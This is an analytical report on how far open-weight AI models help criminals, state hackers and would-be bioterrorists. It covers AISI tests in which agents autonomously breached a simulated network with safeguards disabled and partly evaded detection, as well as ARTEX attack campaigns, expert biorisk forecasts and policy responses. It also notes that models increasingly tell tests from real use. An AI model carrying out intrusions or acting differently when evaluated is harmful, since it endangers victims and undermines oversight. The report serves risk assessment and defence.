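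AISI tested this in late 2026 with Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it had built. Specialists had reviewed the network's security, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every run they completed (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

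Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these figures:

| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Active defenders could matter a good deal. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but hardly any better at evading detection, which it did 52% of the time. It also failed against fully hardened targets.

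Even so, this is good evidence that an agent can replace most of the technical skill an intrusion used to require. OpenAI's definition of a "Critical" cyber capability includes planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both models have reached that level. Besides applying known methods, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, an agent that learns this way does some of the research that builds absorptive capacity, so its user does not have to.

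Of the six attributes in Zhang's list, an agent can supply technical skill and much of the specialist knowledge, and it shortens the time required, but it does not launder stolen money or protect its user from arrest. AISI's specialists set up the models for this test, and no published trial seems to have given such an agent to beginners to see what they could do with it, so it is still uncertain how much skill a user needs to start and direct one.

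The two Astra models are closed, so OpenAI can restrict what the public uses them for. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models continue to trail by four to seven months in cybersecurity, an open-weight model of similar ability will appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027, and nobody will be able to restrict how people use it.

Developers of open-weight models may need longer than usual to match advances as large as those closed models made in April 2026. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones that month, and GLM-5.2 was far from doing so in June. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3, released in August, was only as good as the closed models of early 2026, before those advances. A forecast based on the average lag is still a sensible guide for defenders, because they lose little if they prepare a few months early.

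Open-weight models can already do some serious work of this kind. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks before users received the corrected version. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Specialists ran this experiment too, but many criminals could afford that price.

In a 2025 study, OpenAI found that gpt-oss failed at hacking mainly because it was bad at long tasks. Developers have strong commercial reasons to fix that weakness, since customers want agents that can finish a day's work. A model therefore gets better at attacking networks partly as a by-product of getting better at programming.

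### Tasks outside the computer

Trial and error is quick and cheap on a computer, and the 15 hours that GPT-6.2 Astra typically spent on Zero Energy could include a very large number of attempts. In a laboratory or workshop, a person has to carry out each step, wait for the result, notice what happened and describe it accurately. The agent can only give advice there, so the user's lack of practice matters again.

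Models are getting better at judging physical work from photographs. Epoch AI tests how well they reason about furniture assembly, using 60 photographs of three IKEA products. Scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones. A model that can identify a beginner's mistakes from a photograph should be more useful than one that relies on the beginner's description. But the cause of a failed experiment, unlike a furniture joint, may not be visible.

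Automated laboratories could replace some of the manual skill. Robots in these laboratories handle the samples and an experimenter sends instructions from a computer, so an AI agent could in principle design an experiment, have the machines run it and decide what to try next. This would make some laboratory work more like software work, though slower, because chemical reactions and living cells take time. People would still have to supply the materials, maintain the machines and deal with anything the robots were not built to handle.

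Access is the more important difference for malicious users. Automated laboratories are expensive, and the companies and universities that own them can check who their customers are, examine what they order and refuse the work. A criminal can download a model's weights without anyone's permission but needs the owner's permission to use someone else's robots. This control works only if owners make the checks, and it would weaken if capable machines became cheap enough to buy and run at home.

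## Recorded misuse by criminals and extremists

Open-weight models should make a difference to cyberattacks first, because most of the complements are software. Software makers issued security fixes at record rates in the summer of 2026, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, three officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described such a rise in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*.

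### The autumn of 2026

The NCSC officials blamed much of the rise on "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that connect a language model to hacking tools so that an operator can set a goal and leave the model to choose and carry out the steps. Developers wrote them for security teams to test their own organisations' defences. Attackers have now combined them with what officials called "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The effects on victims ranged from outages to compromised systems, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

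None of the weaknesses was new, and the officials thought ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks they had seen. They said the frameworks work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run. The frameworks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now.

The best-known framework is ARTEX, which a Chinese developer released in July 2026. The code-sharing site GitHub took it down on 8 October after reports of abuse. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the takedown. The takedown did not stop ARTEX from spreading, though some of the panels belong to researchers and security testers.

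Japan has published the most detailed figures. Companies in Japan must report leaks of personal data to a government commission within three to five days of discovery. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, and 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September. The daily rate rose about fivefold, from 10 in September to 52 in early October.

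The number of separate attacks may have risen less than that. One break-in at a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports, and several Japanese police forces may have lost staff data through a single contractor. Some attacks may also have moved from other countries. In News On Japan's *Cyberattacks Hit Japanese Police and Businesses*, John Hultquist of Google says attacks in the United States have levelled off, which suggests that attackers are looking elsewhere. He also says AI helps them work in languages they don't speak. On the other hand, the Japanese figures leave out financial and telecommunications companies.

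On 5 December, the FBI warned in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that campaigns using ARTEX and similar frameworks had been targeting organisations worldwide since at least October. "Super intelligence" is the American government's current term for AI. The FBI did not say how many incidents there had been. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" incidents but did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. Like the NCSC, CISA thinks the frameworks have made attacks faster and more widespread without changing the methods.

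Private companies report a similar rise. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 security firms, which reported increases in breaches of 30% to 100%. These firms sell protection against the threat, and they did not all agree about it. But government agencies in two countries and a Japanese regulator, none of which sells protection, also reported increases or numerous incidents, so the rise is very probably real.

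### Open-weight models or AI in general

Much less of this evidence concerns open-weight models. Officials and analysts think AI helped with many of the Japanese breaches, but the breach figures do not record which attackers used it or which models they used. The Reuters survey concerned AI in general. The NCSC mentioned open models together with resold access to hosted ones, and did not estimate how many attacks involved each.

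ARTEX is open-source but contains no model of its own, and whoever runs it can connect it to an open-weight model or a hosted one, so its use alone is not evidence about open weights. In the blog post *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, security engineer Vehent (2026) says that the ARTEX campaigns up to October used mid-range open-weight models, and that closing accounts does not stop attackers who run the model themselves.

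The security company CrowdStrike names a model in one case, saying that a China-linked group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX with DeepSeek to target more than 200 organisations. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that no government or victim had confirmed this in the reports it drew on. In July, Poireault's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (2026) described a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also sells hosted access, so an attacker's use of DeepSeek does not by itself show that releasing the weights made the attack possible.

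The link to open weights is clearest in the production of sexual images of children. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man with making such images using Stable Diffusion, an image model with public weights. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had warned a year earlier that offenders could download everything they needed and then produce the images offline, where nobody could detect them. These offenders need very little besides the model, as Kapoor and colleagues found for sexual images of adults.

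### Who the attackers were

The groups behind the best-documented attacks were already capable and had broken into government networks for years without AI agents. Microsoft found that Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, had used ARTEX in an attack that reached customers of the software company ConnectWise. ARTEX's agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud systems, and in several cases the group gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. American officials have also linked ARTEX to breaches of CIA and FBI systems by China-linked hackers (Constantin, 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*).

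AI has mostly helped state-backed hackers carry out more attacks. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began handing routine tasks to AI, and that they also used it to develop advanced malicious software. In January 2025, Google had found that government-backed groups were using its Gemini model for research, translation and correcting code, which made them faster but gave them no new abilities. In November 2025, Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group that had Claude carry out 80 to 90% of the work in a campaign against about 30 organisations. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and the model sometimes wrongly reported finding working passwords.

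A low success rate matters less when each attempt takes little effort. Vapor Panda planted malware at nine of the 200 or more organisations it targeted, less than 5%. A human team that had to spend a week on each target might have given up.

There are also cases of people who had little skill to begin with:

- In 2024, a Tokyo court convicted a 25-year-old with no background in computing who had used AI chatbots to create ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Police did not find that it had harmed anyone.
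- In August 2025, Anthropic reported on a ransomware seller in Britain who seemed unable to write the difficult parts without Claude. He, she or they advertised versions at $400 to $1,200.
- In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking individual or small group with limited skills had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries.

The Amazon case is the strongest evidence of uplift, because the attackers achieved something that would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. They succeeded against poorly protected systems, but they mostly failed at anything more complicated and moved on when a network was well defended. The first two cases show that a beginner can obtain a working, or at least saleable, product, but they don't show that the beginner could have carried out a profitable attack with it. None of the attackers in the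 three cases is known to have used a downloaded model.

Some evidence suggests that the frameworks now require even less of their users. Eric Loui of CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the operator chose the target and gave only rudimentary instructions. The agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes. In a demonstration reported by News On Japan, the Tokyo security company S&J gave ARTEX three lines of instructions in Japanese, and about three minutes later the tool had retrieved email addresses and passwords from a test target. Short instructions do not prove that the user is unskilled, since an expert may have learned that nothing more is necessary, and S&J's staff were certainly not beginners. But a beginner could type the same three lines if somebody had already set up the software.

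In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), NCSC officials say that the agents' tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to", but also that the frameworks amount to "an uplift in capability". These statements are compatible because attackers could already get the tools, and the agents add the knowledge, speed and persistence to use them. The agents therefore save skilled attackers time and may let unskilled ones succeed for the first time.

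Finding unknown flaws probably still takes more skill. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, linked the large-scale discovery of new flaws to AI tools used "by sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals". The autumn attacks used old flaws, and the knowledge needed to exploit them was already public. AI would have helped beginners much less if fewer organisations had left known flaws unfixed.

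### Extremists and lone attackers

Extremists have used AI most visibly for propaganda. After Islamic State's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, its supporters circulated video news bulletins with AI-generated presenters. A propagandist can publish a model's output almost unchanged. Planning an attack takes more than a model's output, and the known cases of AI use in attack planning mostly involve questions that people might otherwise have typed into a search engine.

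On 1 January 2025, a serving US Army soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring seven people, and killed himself. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and other parts of his plan. OpenAI replied that the model had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. As a member of the Special Forces, he had far more relevant training than most people who might ask such questions.

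In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal investigators said he had used an AI chat application to research explosives. They also said another man had shipped him large quantities of a chemical ingredient and stayed at his home, where the two experimented together. The public record does not show how much the chatbot contributed.

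Tech Against Terrorism, which ran the benchmark of models' answers to terrorists' questions, also keeps a list of incidents. By mid-2026 the list included more than 30 plots and attacks in which AI had served as an operational assistant, linked to over 70 deaths and at least 11 AI tools. That is too many to dismiss, but the list can include cases in which the attacker would have succeeded without AI. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown that separates answers the attacker depended on from ordinary research.

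Some terrorism researchers argue that AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, because terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt. Tech Against Terrorism accepts most of this but draws the opposite conclusion about open weights, because an altered model on a private computer is all three. This is true for someone who wants advice, a translation or encouragement. For someone who wants to build a weapon, the model may be cheap and simple, but building the weapon still takes other work that is neither cheap nor simple.

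No biological or chemical attack appears to have been publicly tied to an open-weight model. In October 2026 the Belfer Center still treated the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, as a future event, and made nine predictions about how it might happen.

### What the record misses

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can report misuse in detail because they can read what people type into their hosted models, but they have no logs from models people run on their own computers. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, adds that malicious activity is difficult to trace to a particular open-weight model. Published cases therefore over-represent hosted models, and counting those cases cannot show which kind of model criminals prefer.

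Evidence about local use usually has to come from the attackers' own equipment. CrowdStrike recovered Vapor Panda's transcripts because the group's control server was sometimes exposed to the internet, and it identified ARTEX in attacks on South Korean financial companies from files on the operators' systems. Police may find similar evidence on a suspect's laptop. Careful attackers leave less of it, so the record of open-weight misuse probably overrepresents careless ones. Some may be careless because they are inexperienced, which could make attackers look less skilled than they are. But security companies also watch state groups especially closely, which has the opposite effect.

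Reports also leave out failed attempts. A beginner who gives up after a week with a downloaded model harms nobody, so the attempt goes unreported. Researchers therefore see the successes but don't know how many people tried, and cannot calculate a success rate to compare with those from controlled trials. Police cases are also slow to appear, so an arrest or trial in 2026 may concern what someone did with a model from 2024.

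A rise in attacks also does not show who gained the ability to carry them out. Suppose that 100 skilled groups made ten attacks each last year, and that the total has since doubled to 2,000 (these figures are invented). The same groups may each have made 20 attacks, or 1,000 newcomers may have made one each. Only the second case would mean that AI had given new people the ability to attack. To tell which happened, investigators need to know who the attackers were and what they could do before. Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI identified no perpetrators and announced no arrests in its December warning. Martin reports that the FBI had earlier said both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using ARTEX.

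### Why cyber and biological misuse differ

There have been many recorded cyberattacks and no known biological ones, as one would expect if complements matter. An attacker can download a framework as easily as a model, and the two together provide much of the skill and labour that an intrusion requires. The targets are already connected to the internet. Biological work still needs materials and practical skill, which nobody can download. Cybercrime also needs some complements that are not software, such as ways to collect a ransom and avoid arrest, and the autumn reports contain no evidence that AI has made either much easier.

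Other explanations fit the contrast too. Cybercrime pays, so many people attempt it, whereas very few want to spread a disease. Cyberattacks were also common before AI, so investigators could notice a rise within weeks. Biological attacks were so rare that even a large increase in the risk could go unnoticed for years. The two serious non-state attempts that Bleek counted average about one every 18 years between 1990 and 2026. If AI had made such attempts five times as frequent for the past two years, the expected number in that time would be about 0.56, and the chance of seeing none would still be 57%.

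## Expert forecasts, threat profiles and release decisions

Where the record of attacks is too limited to be useful, governments and AI companies ask experts for estimates. Researchers have since checked a few of these estimates against results.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with excellent records in general forecasting. They asked how likely humans were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then asked again on the assumption that AI had made particular advances. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the specialists' median answers:

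| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make a flu virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

A steady annual risk of 0.3% gives about a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade, and a steady 1.5% gives about 14%.

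The estimate with safeguards is the most relevant to open weights. It assumes that leading models have closed weights and resist attempts to get round their safeguards, and that major economies require companies selling made-to-order DNA to screen their customers and orders. The specialists thought these measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but their 0.4% estimate doesn't separate the effect of each measure. If DNA screening accounts for most of the reduction, governments could get most of the benefit without restricting open weights.

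Most of the specialists expected AI to reach these abilities between 2030 and 2040. Within months, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already matched top virologists on the troubleshooting test. Given that result, the specialists' answers, taken literally, imply a risk of 1.5%.

A later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, casts some doubt on that reading. It questioned 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). By then o3 had passed the test, yet the median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. These were mostly different people, and some may not have heard about o3 or may have trusted the companies' safeguards. Still, the test result seemed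 to multiply estimates of the risk by five when it was hypothetical, but apparently had much less effect once it had happened.

Answers also varied widely around the median. In the later survey, the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

### How the trial forecasts fared

Parry and colleagues also asked their 77 participants to predict the Active Site trial, in which models did not measurably help more novices to finish the three core laboratory tasks. These are the median predictions:

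| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All participants | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best, yet their forecasts were the least accurate. This could partly be chance, since there were only 17 of them, but the former weapons scientists whom Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed made a similar mistake at first.

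In one survey, experts underestimated how soon a model would do well on a virology test, and in the other they overestimated how much models would help beginners in a laboratory. A government that relied on test scores alone would probably overestimate that help too.

After learning the results, 65 of the participants answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems right, because a trial of novices using mid-2025 models is weak evidence about trained people or later models. The answers were also closer together, but participants had by then seen each other's forecasts, and agreement reached that way is weaker evidence than independent agreement.

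Participants then imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. Their median estimate of the risk rose to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift for novices would thus only roughly double the estimated risk, presumably because much of it comes from other sources, such as laboratory accidents, which the definition includes.

They didn't expect such a result soon. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with models would succeed in a 2026 trial, and 11% in 2030. The forecast looks low if Rodriguez and colleagues are right that the 2026 models no longer give much of the bad advice that held people back in 2025.

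### What developers could not rule out

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that progress in AI's scientific abilities has heightened concern about biological weapons. It notes that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Failing to rule out a danger is different from showing that it exists, and the Active Site trial is a reminder of how large the difference can be. A company that hosts its model can add filters while it gathers more evidence, but a developer releasing open weights has to settle the question before publishing them. The report also finds that testing before release has become less reliable, partly because models can more often tell a test from real use.

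In October 2026, the Belfer Center published nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, explained the work to Pazzanese (2026) in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. The researchers count an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, so a large cyberattack could qualify without hurting anyone. Casper expects that the attackers will probably have used either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

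This prediction is fairly safe, since it excludes little besides well-protected closed models. It also wouldn't settle whether complements are the limiting factor. To determine that, investigators would need to find out what training and equipment the attackers had beforehand, and whether they could have carried out the attack without the model.

### The attacker developers have in mind

Any estimate of risk depends on who is supposed to be using the model. Zhang collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies that twelve leading developers had published by April 2026. In these policies, companies explain how they test for severe risks and what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. The descriptions vary a great deal:

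| Developer | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacker | Cyber attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Someone with an undergraduate's understanding |
| Anthropic | People with, for example, a science degree; for novel weapons, teams with expert backing | None described |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Well-resourced states |
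| Magic | A non-expert or an expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Cohere, Naver, Nvidia | None described | None described |

OpenAI calls anyone with a basic relevant technical background a novice, but Zhang and colleagues included English and film graduates among their novices, so their results are weak evidence about the people OpenAI's threshold is meant to cover. Zhang adds that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly not published descriptions of the attackers they worry about, although, unlike developers of closed models, they cannot correct a mistake after release.

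His remedy is to describe every attacker by the same six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers:

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types requests into an existing service | Does what experts thought impossible |
| Domain knowledge | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One to four people who do everything | 100 or more people, with formal ways of keeping knowledge |
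| Infrastructure | What anyone can get | Large permanent facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months |

Zhang based some of the tiers on past attacks. Of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000 in 2026 money. About one in five of 272 American plots with usable dates took ten days or less to plan. Most of these plotters had far less money than the million-dollar adversary in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, and many spent less time than Active Site's volunteers.

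An evaluator can use these attributes to specify absorptive capacity before a test begins. The evaluator chooses participants for their domain knowledge and skill with AI, then sets the team size, equipment, budget and deadline. If no people take part, the evaluator can give the model hints at the steps an attacker would already understand, and allow as many attempts as that attacker could make. Zhang wants evaluators to write the profile down in advance, as medical researchers do with their analysis plans, so that nobody can choose the attacker afterwards to suit the result. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay on the Active Site trial, proposes something similar for open-weight models: researchers would adapt a model within set limits on computing, data and expertise, then test what people could do with it.

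The scheme leaves out some of what made groups succeed or fail in the past. Aum Shinrikyo would score well on organisation, infrastructure, money and time, but its members lied to their leader about their progress. Zhang's tiers for organisation measure a group's size and structure, but not whether its members can admit a failure or how much the group has to hide.

### Two profiles compared

Zhang works through two invented attackers who might both pass for "moderately capable":

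| | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Biological attack | Cyberattack for money |
| Domain knowledge | Graduate training | Basic concepts |
| Organisation | Alone | Five people with an informal leader |
| Infrastructure | Shared university laboratory | Rented machines and commercial hacking tools |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | One to six months | A day to a week |

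The researcher already has most of the knowledge a model could offer, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps with planning, and using participants with doctorates. The researcher is short of money and of unobserved time in someone else's laboratory. A model provides neither, though it might help the researcher waste less of both. For developers who worry about such a person, the only evidence available is from the trials of written plans.

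The criminals lack knowledge of their targets, which a model can supply, and they have the money to pay for computing. If an AI agent can also carry out the attack, little else they need is hard to get until they have to collect and launder the proceeds. A test with biology novices would not measure how much a model helps these criminals.

Even when tiers are defined, people can disagree about which one someone belongs in. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience of AI beyond ordinary consumer services, but places them in the second tier of technical sophistication, which is for people who run their own models. With an open-weight release, the researcher can work in private only if they can run the model themselves.

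### Many novices or fewer trained people

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people. If a model gave them an easy way to kill millions, he writes, "sooner or later one of them will do it". Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, which quotes him, were still more concerned about skilled people than novices.

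The best argument for Amodei's concern is that people who want to commit mass murder are far more likely to be novices than experts. A reader of *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argued that if one American in a million would kill millions given the chance, there are 300 such people in the population, but only an expected 0.2 among the country's 200,000 biologists with doctorates. On those numbers, a biologist would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to be equally dangerous.

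The essay's author replied that a model will help people with partial training past their particular obstacles long before it can take a complete beginner through difficult laboratory work. On this view, a government that waits for trials to show uplift in novices will act too late. The author also cited Aum and the 2001 anthrax letters as cases in which the attackers were trained.

A model that supplies one missing piece can add much more risk when the user already has the others, as an invented example shows. Suppose an attempt has four stages. A partly trained person has a 0.9 chance of passing three of them and a 0.1 chance of passing the other, while a novice has a 0.1 chance at every stage. A model raises both people's chance at the trained person's weak stage from 0.1 to 0.9. Both become nine times as likely to succeed overall, but the trained person goes from 7% to 66% and the novice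 from 0.01% to 0.09%. About 730 novices using the model would add as much risk as this one trained person.

If everyone is equally willing to attempt an attack, 1,500 novices for every biologist is more than enough to make novices the greater danger. But Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, assumes that a laboratory biologist with a doctorate who could make a virus is 30 times as likely to try as a capable person with no science degree. On that assumption, the 1,500 novices are equivalent to only 50 who are as willing as the biologist, and trained people are the greater danger. Hardly any data exist to settle the question. The United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year and has had very few biological attacks, which suggests that willingness is rare among trained people but doesn't show how it compares with everyone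 else's.

Righetti's own model includes a group in between. He estimated what would happen if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science, technology, engineering or mathematics degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them to plan an attack. Multiplying his figures for each group's size, ability and willingness gives these expected numbers of attempts a year by capable people:

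| Group | Size | Could make a virus, now and with such AI | Expected attempts a year, now and with such AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with doctorates | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.009, 0.018 |
| Science and technology graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.006, 0.132 |
| Everyone else | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.002, 0.040 |

After allowing for arrests and for attacks that fail to spread, Righetti estimates the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15% now and 1.0% with such AI. His 90% ranges are very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% and 0.15% to 13% respectively. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave somewhat lower estimates.

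In this calculation, biologists make about half of the attempts today, but with the stronger AI, graduates make about 70%, because they are numerous and already have some knowledge. Much of this result depends on the assumption that 10% more graduates would succeed. The data from the Active Site trial were compatible with at most about 7 more successes per 100 on the core tasks, although most participants had not yet graduated.

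The essay suggests a way to study trained people, who are hard to compare with one another because their experience varies so much. Each person would do one task with only the internet and a similar task with a model, and researchers would compare that person's two results. Half the participants would use the model first, and the other half would use it second.

### If complements are the limiting factor

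If an attack depends on something scarce, governments can restrict access to it instead of to the model. For biology, the most obvious candidate is DNA, because the companies that make it to order can check who is buying it and what they want. Screening works whichever model the buyer has used, including those already on thousands of hard drives, and it also works if the buyer has used no AI at all. David Manheim, who founded a research group on such risks, told Transformer that "the vast majority of things" that would reduce biological risk have nothing to do with AI.

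The United States had not made screening compulsory when Transformer reported on it in early 2026. In October 2023, President Biden ordered federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. President Trump revoked that order and issued another that would also have covered researchers without federal funding, but no new rules were issued by the deadline. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar then introduced a bill to require screening.

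Screening must be updated as models improve. None of the models tested, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6, could reliably design orders that both worked and evaded screening. A later model might, and companies would then need better checks. Screening could also extend to automated laboratories and companies that rent out computing power.

Controls on materials don't prevent crimes that require no materials. The nearest equivalent for cyberattacks is fixing known flaws, which would have stopped nearly all the attacks British officials saw in autumn 2026. Offenders who make sexual images from real photographs already have everything they need, so controls on complements offer very little protection.

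### If complements are eroding

Zhang and colleagues drew a more worrying conclusion from their novices' large gains on computer tasks. They argue that a lack of expertise used to be a natural barrier to hazardous experiments, and that people can now get that expertise from a general-purpose model. If models begin to replace practical skill as well, controlling materials will provide a smaller margin of safety, and the case for acting on the models themselves will become stronger.

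Developers could leave dangerous material out of the training data. Manheim suggests excluding the microbiology of infectious diseases altogether, and accepts that this would make models less useful to some researchers. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that such filtering slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them, since they can train the missing knowledge back in. Filtering will offer less protection if coding agents become able to do this retraining.

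Developers could also restrict or delay the release of weights. Özcan and colleagues proposed in February 2026 that the degree of openness should depend on a rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. They found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model. Intermediate options between hosting a model and publishing its weights include giving the weights to vetted researchers. However, this restriction fails if any recipient leaks the weights, even through carelessness.

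Delaying the release of a model's weights only postpones the harm unless people use the time to prepare. A developer who hosts the model for six months first can see what people try to do with it, and software makers can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have unmonitored copies.

### What American policy has done

In July 2024 NTIA recommended that the US government monitor the risks of open weights and be ready to act, but not restrict the weights yet. This was a reasonable response to thin evidence, but it depends on somebody deciding what evidence would be enough to act on. Zhang notes that government bodies have recognised restrictions on open weights as one of the strongest available safeguards, yet have no clear procedure for moving from monitoring to restriction.

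Export controls are one possible tool. A rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025. Two months later, its AI Action Plan encouraged developers to release open models. Controls on chips could slow foreign developers who want to train stronger open-weight models, but they don't help when the developer is American. No export control can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

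An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to adopt a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release and to develop classified tests that determine which models have advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also has agreements with the major AI companies to test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before deployment. The Combating Terrorism Center complains that nobody plans to systematically measure how models respond to requests for help with terrorism specifically.

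Voluntary review gives the government more information than it had in 2024, but developers can decline to take part, and several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. Public pressure may make up for some of these limits. The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues for objecting when companies break their safety commitments, weaken them without making a reasonable public case, or mislead people about the dangers.

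### Deciding when a mistake is permanent

Refusing to release a safe model also does harm. Researchers cannot study it freely, people with confidential data or neglected languages have fewer options, and a few companies keep more power over a widely used technology. It also hurts defenders, many of whom rely on open models. Zhang thinks the argument about defenders has weakened, because an attacker needs only one success and can tolerate unreliable tools more easily than a defender.

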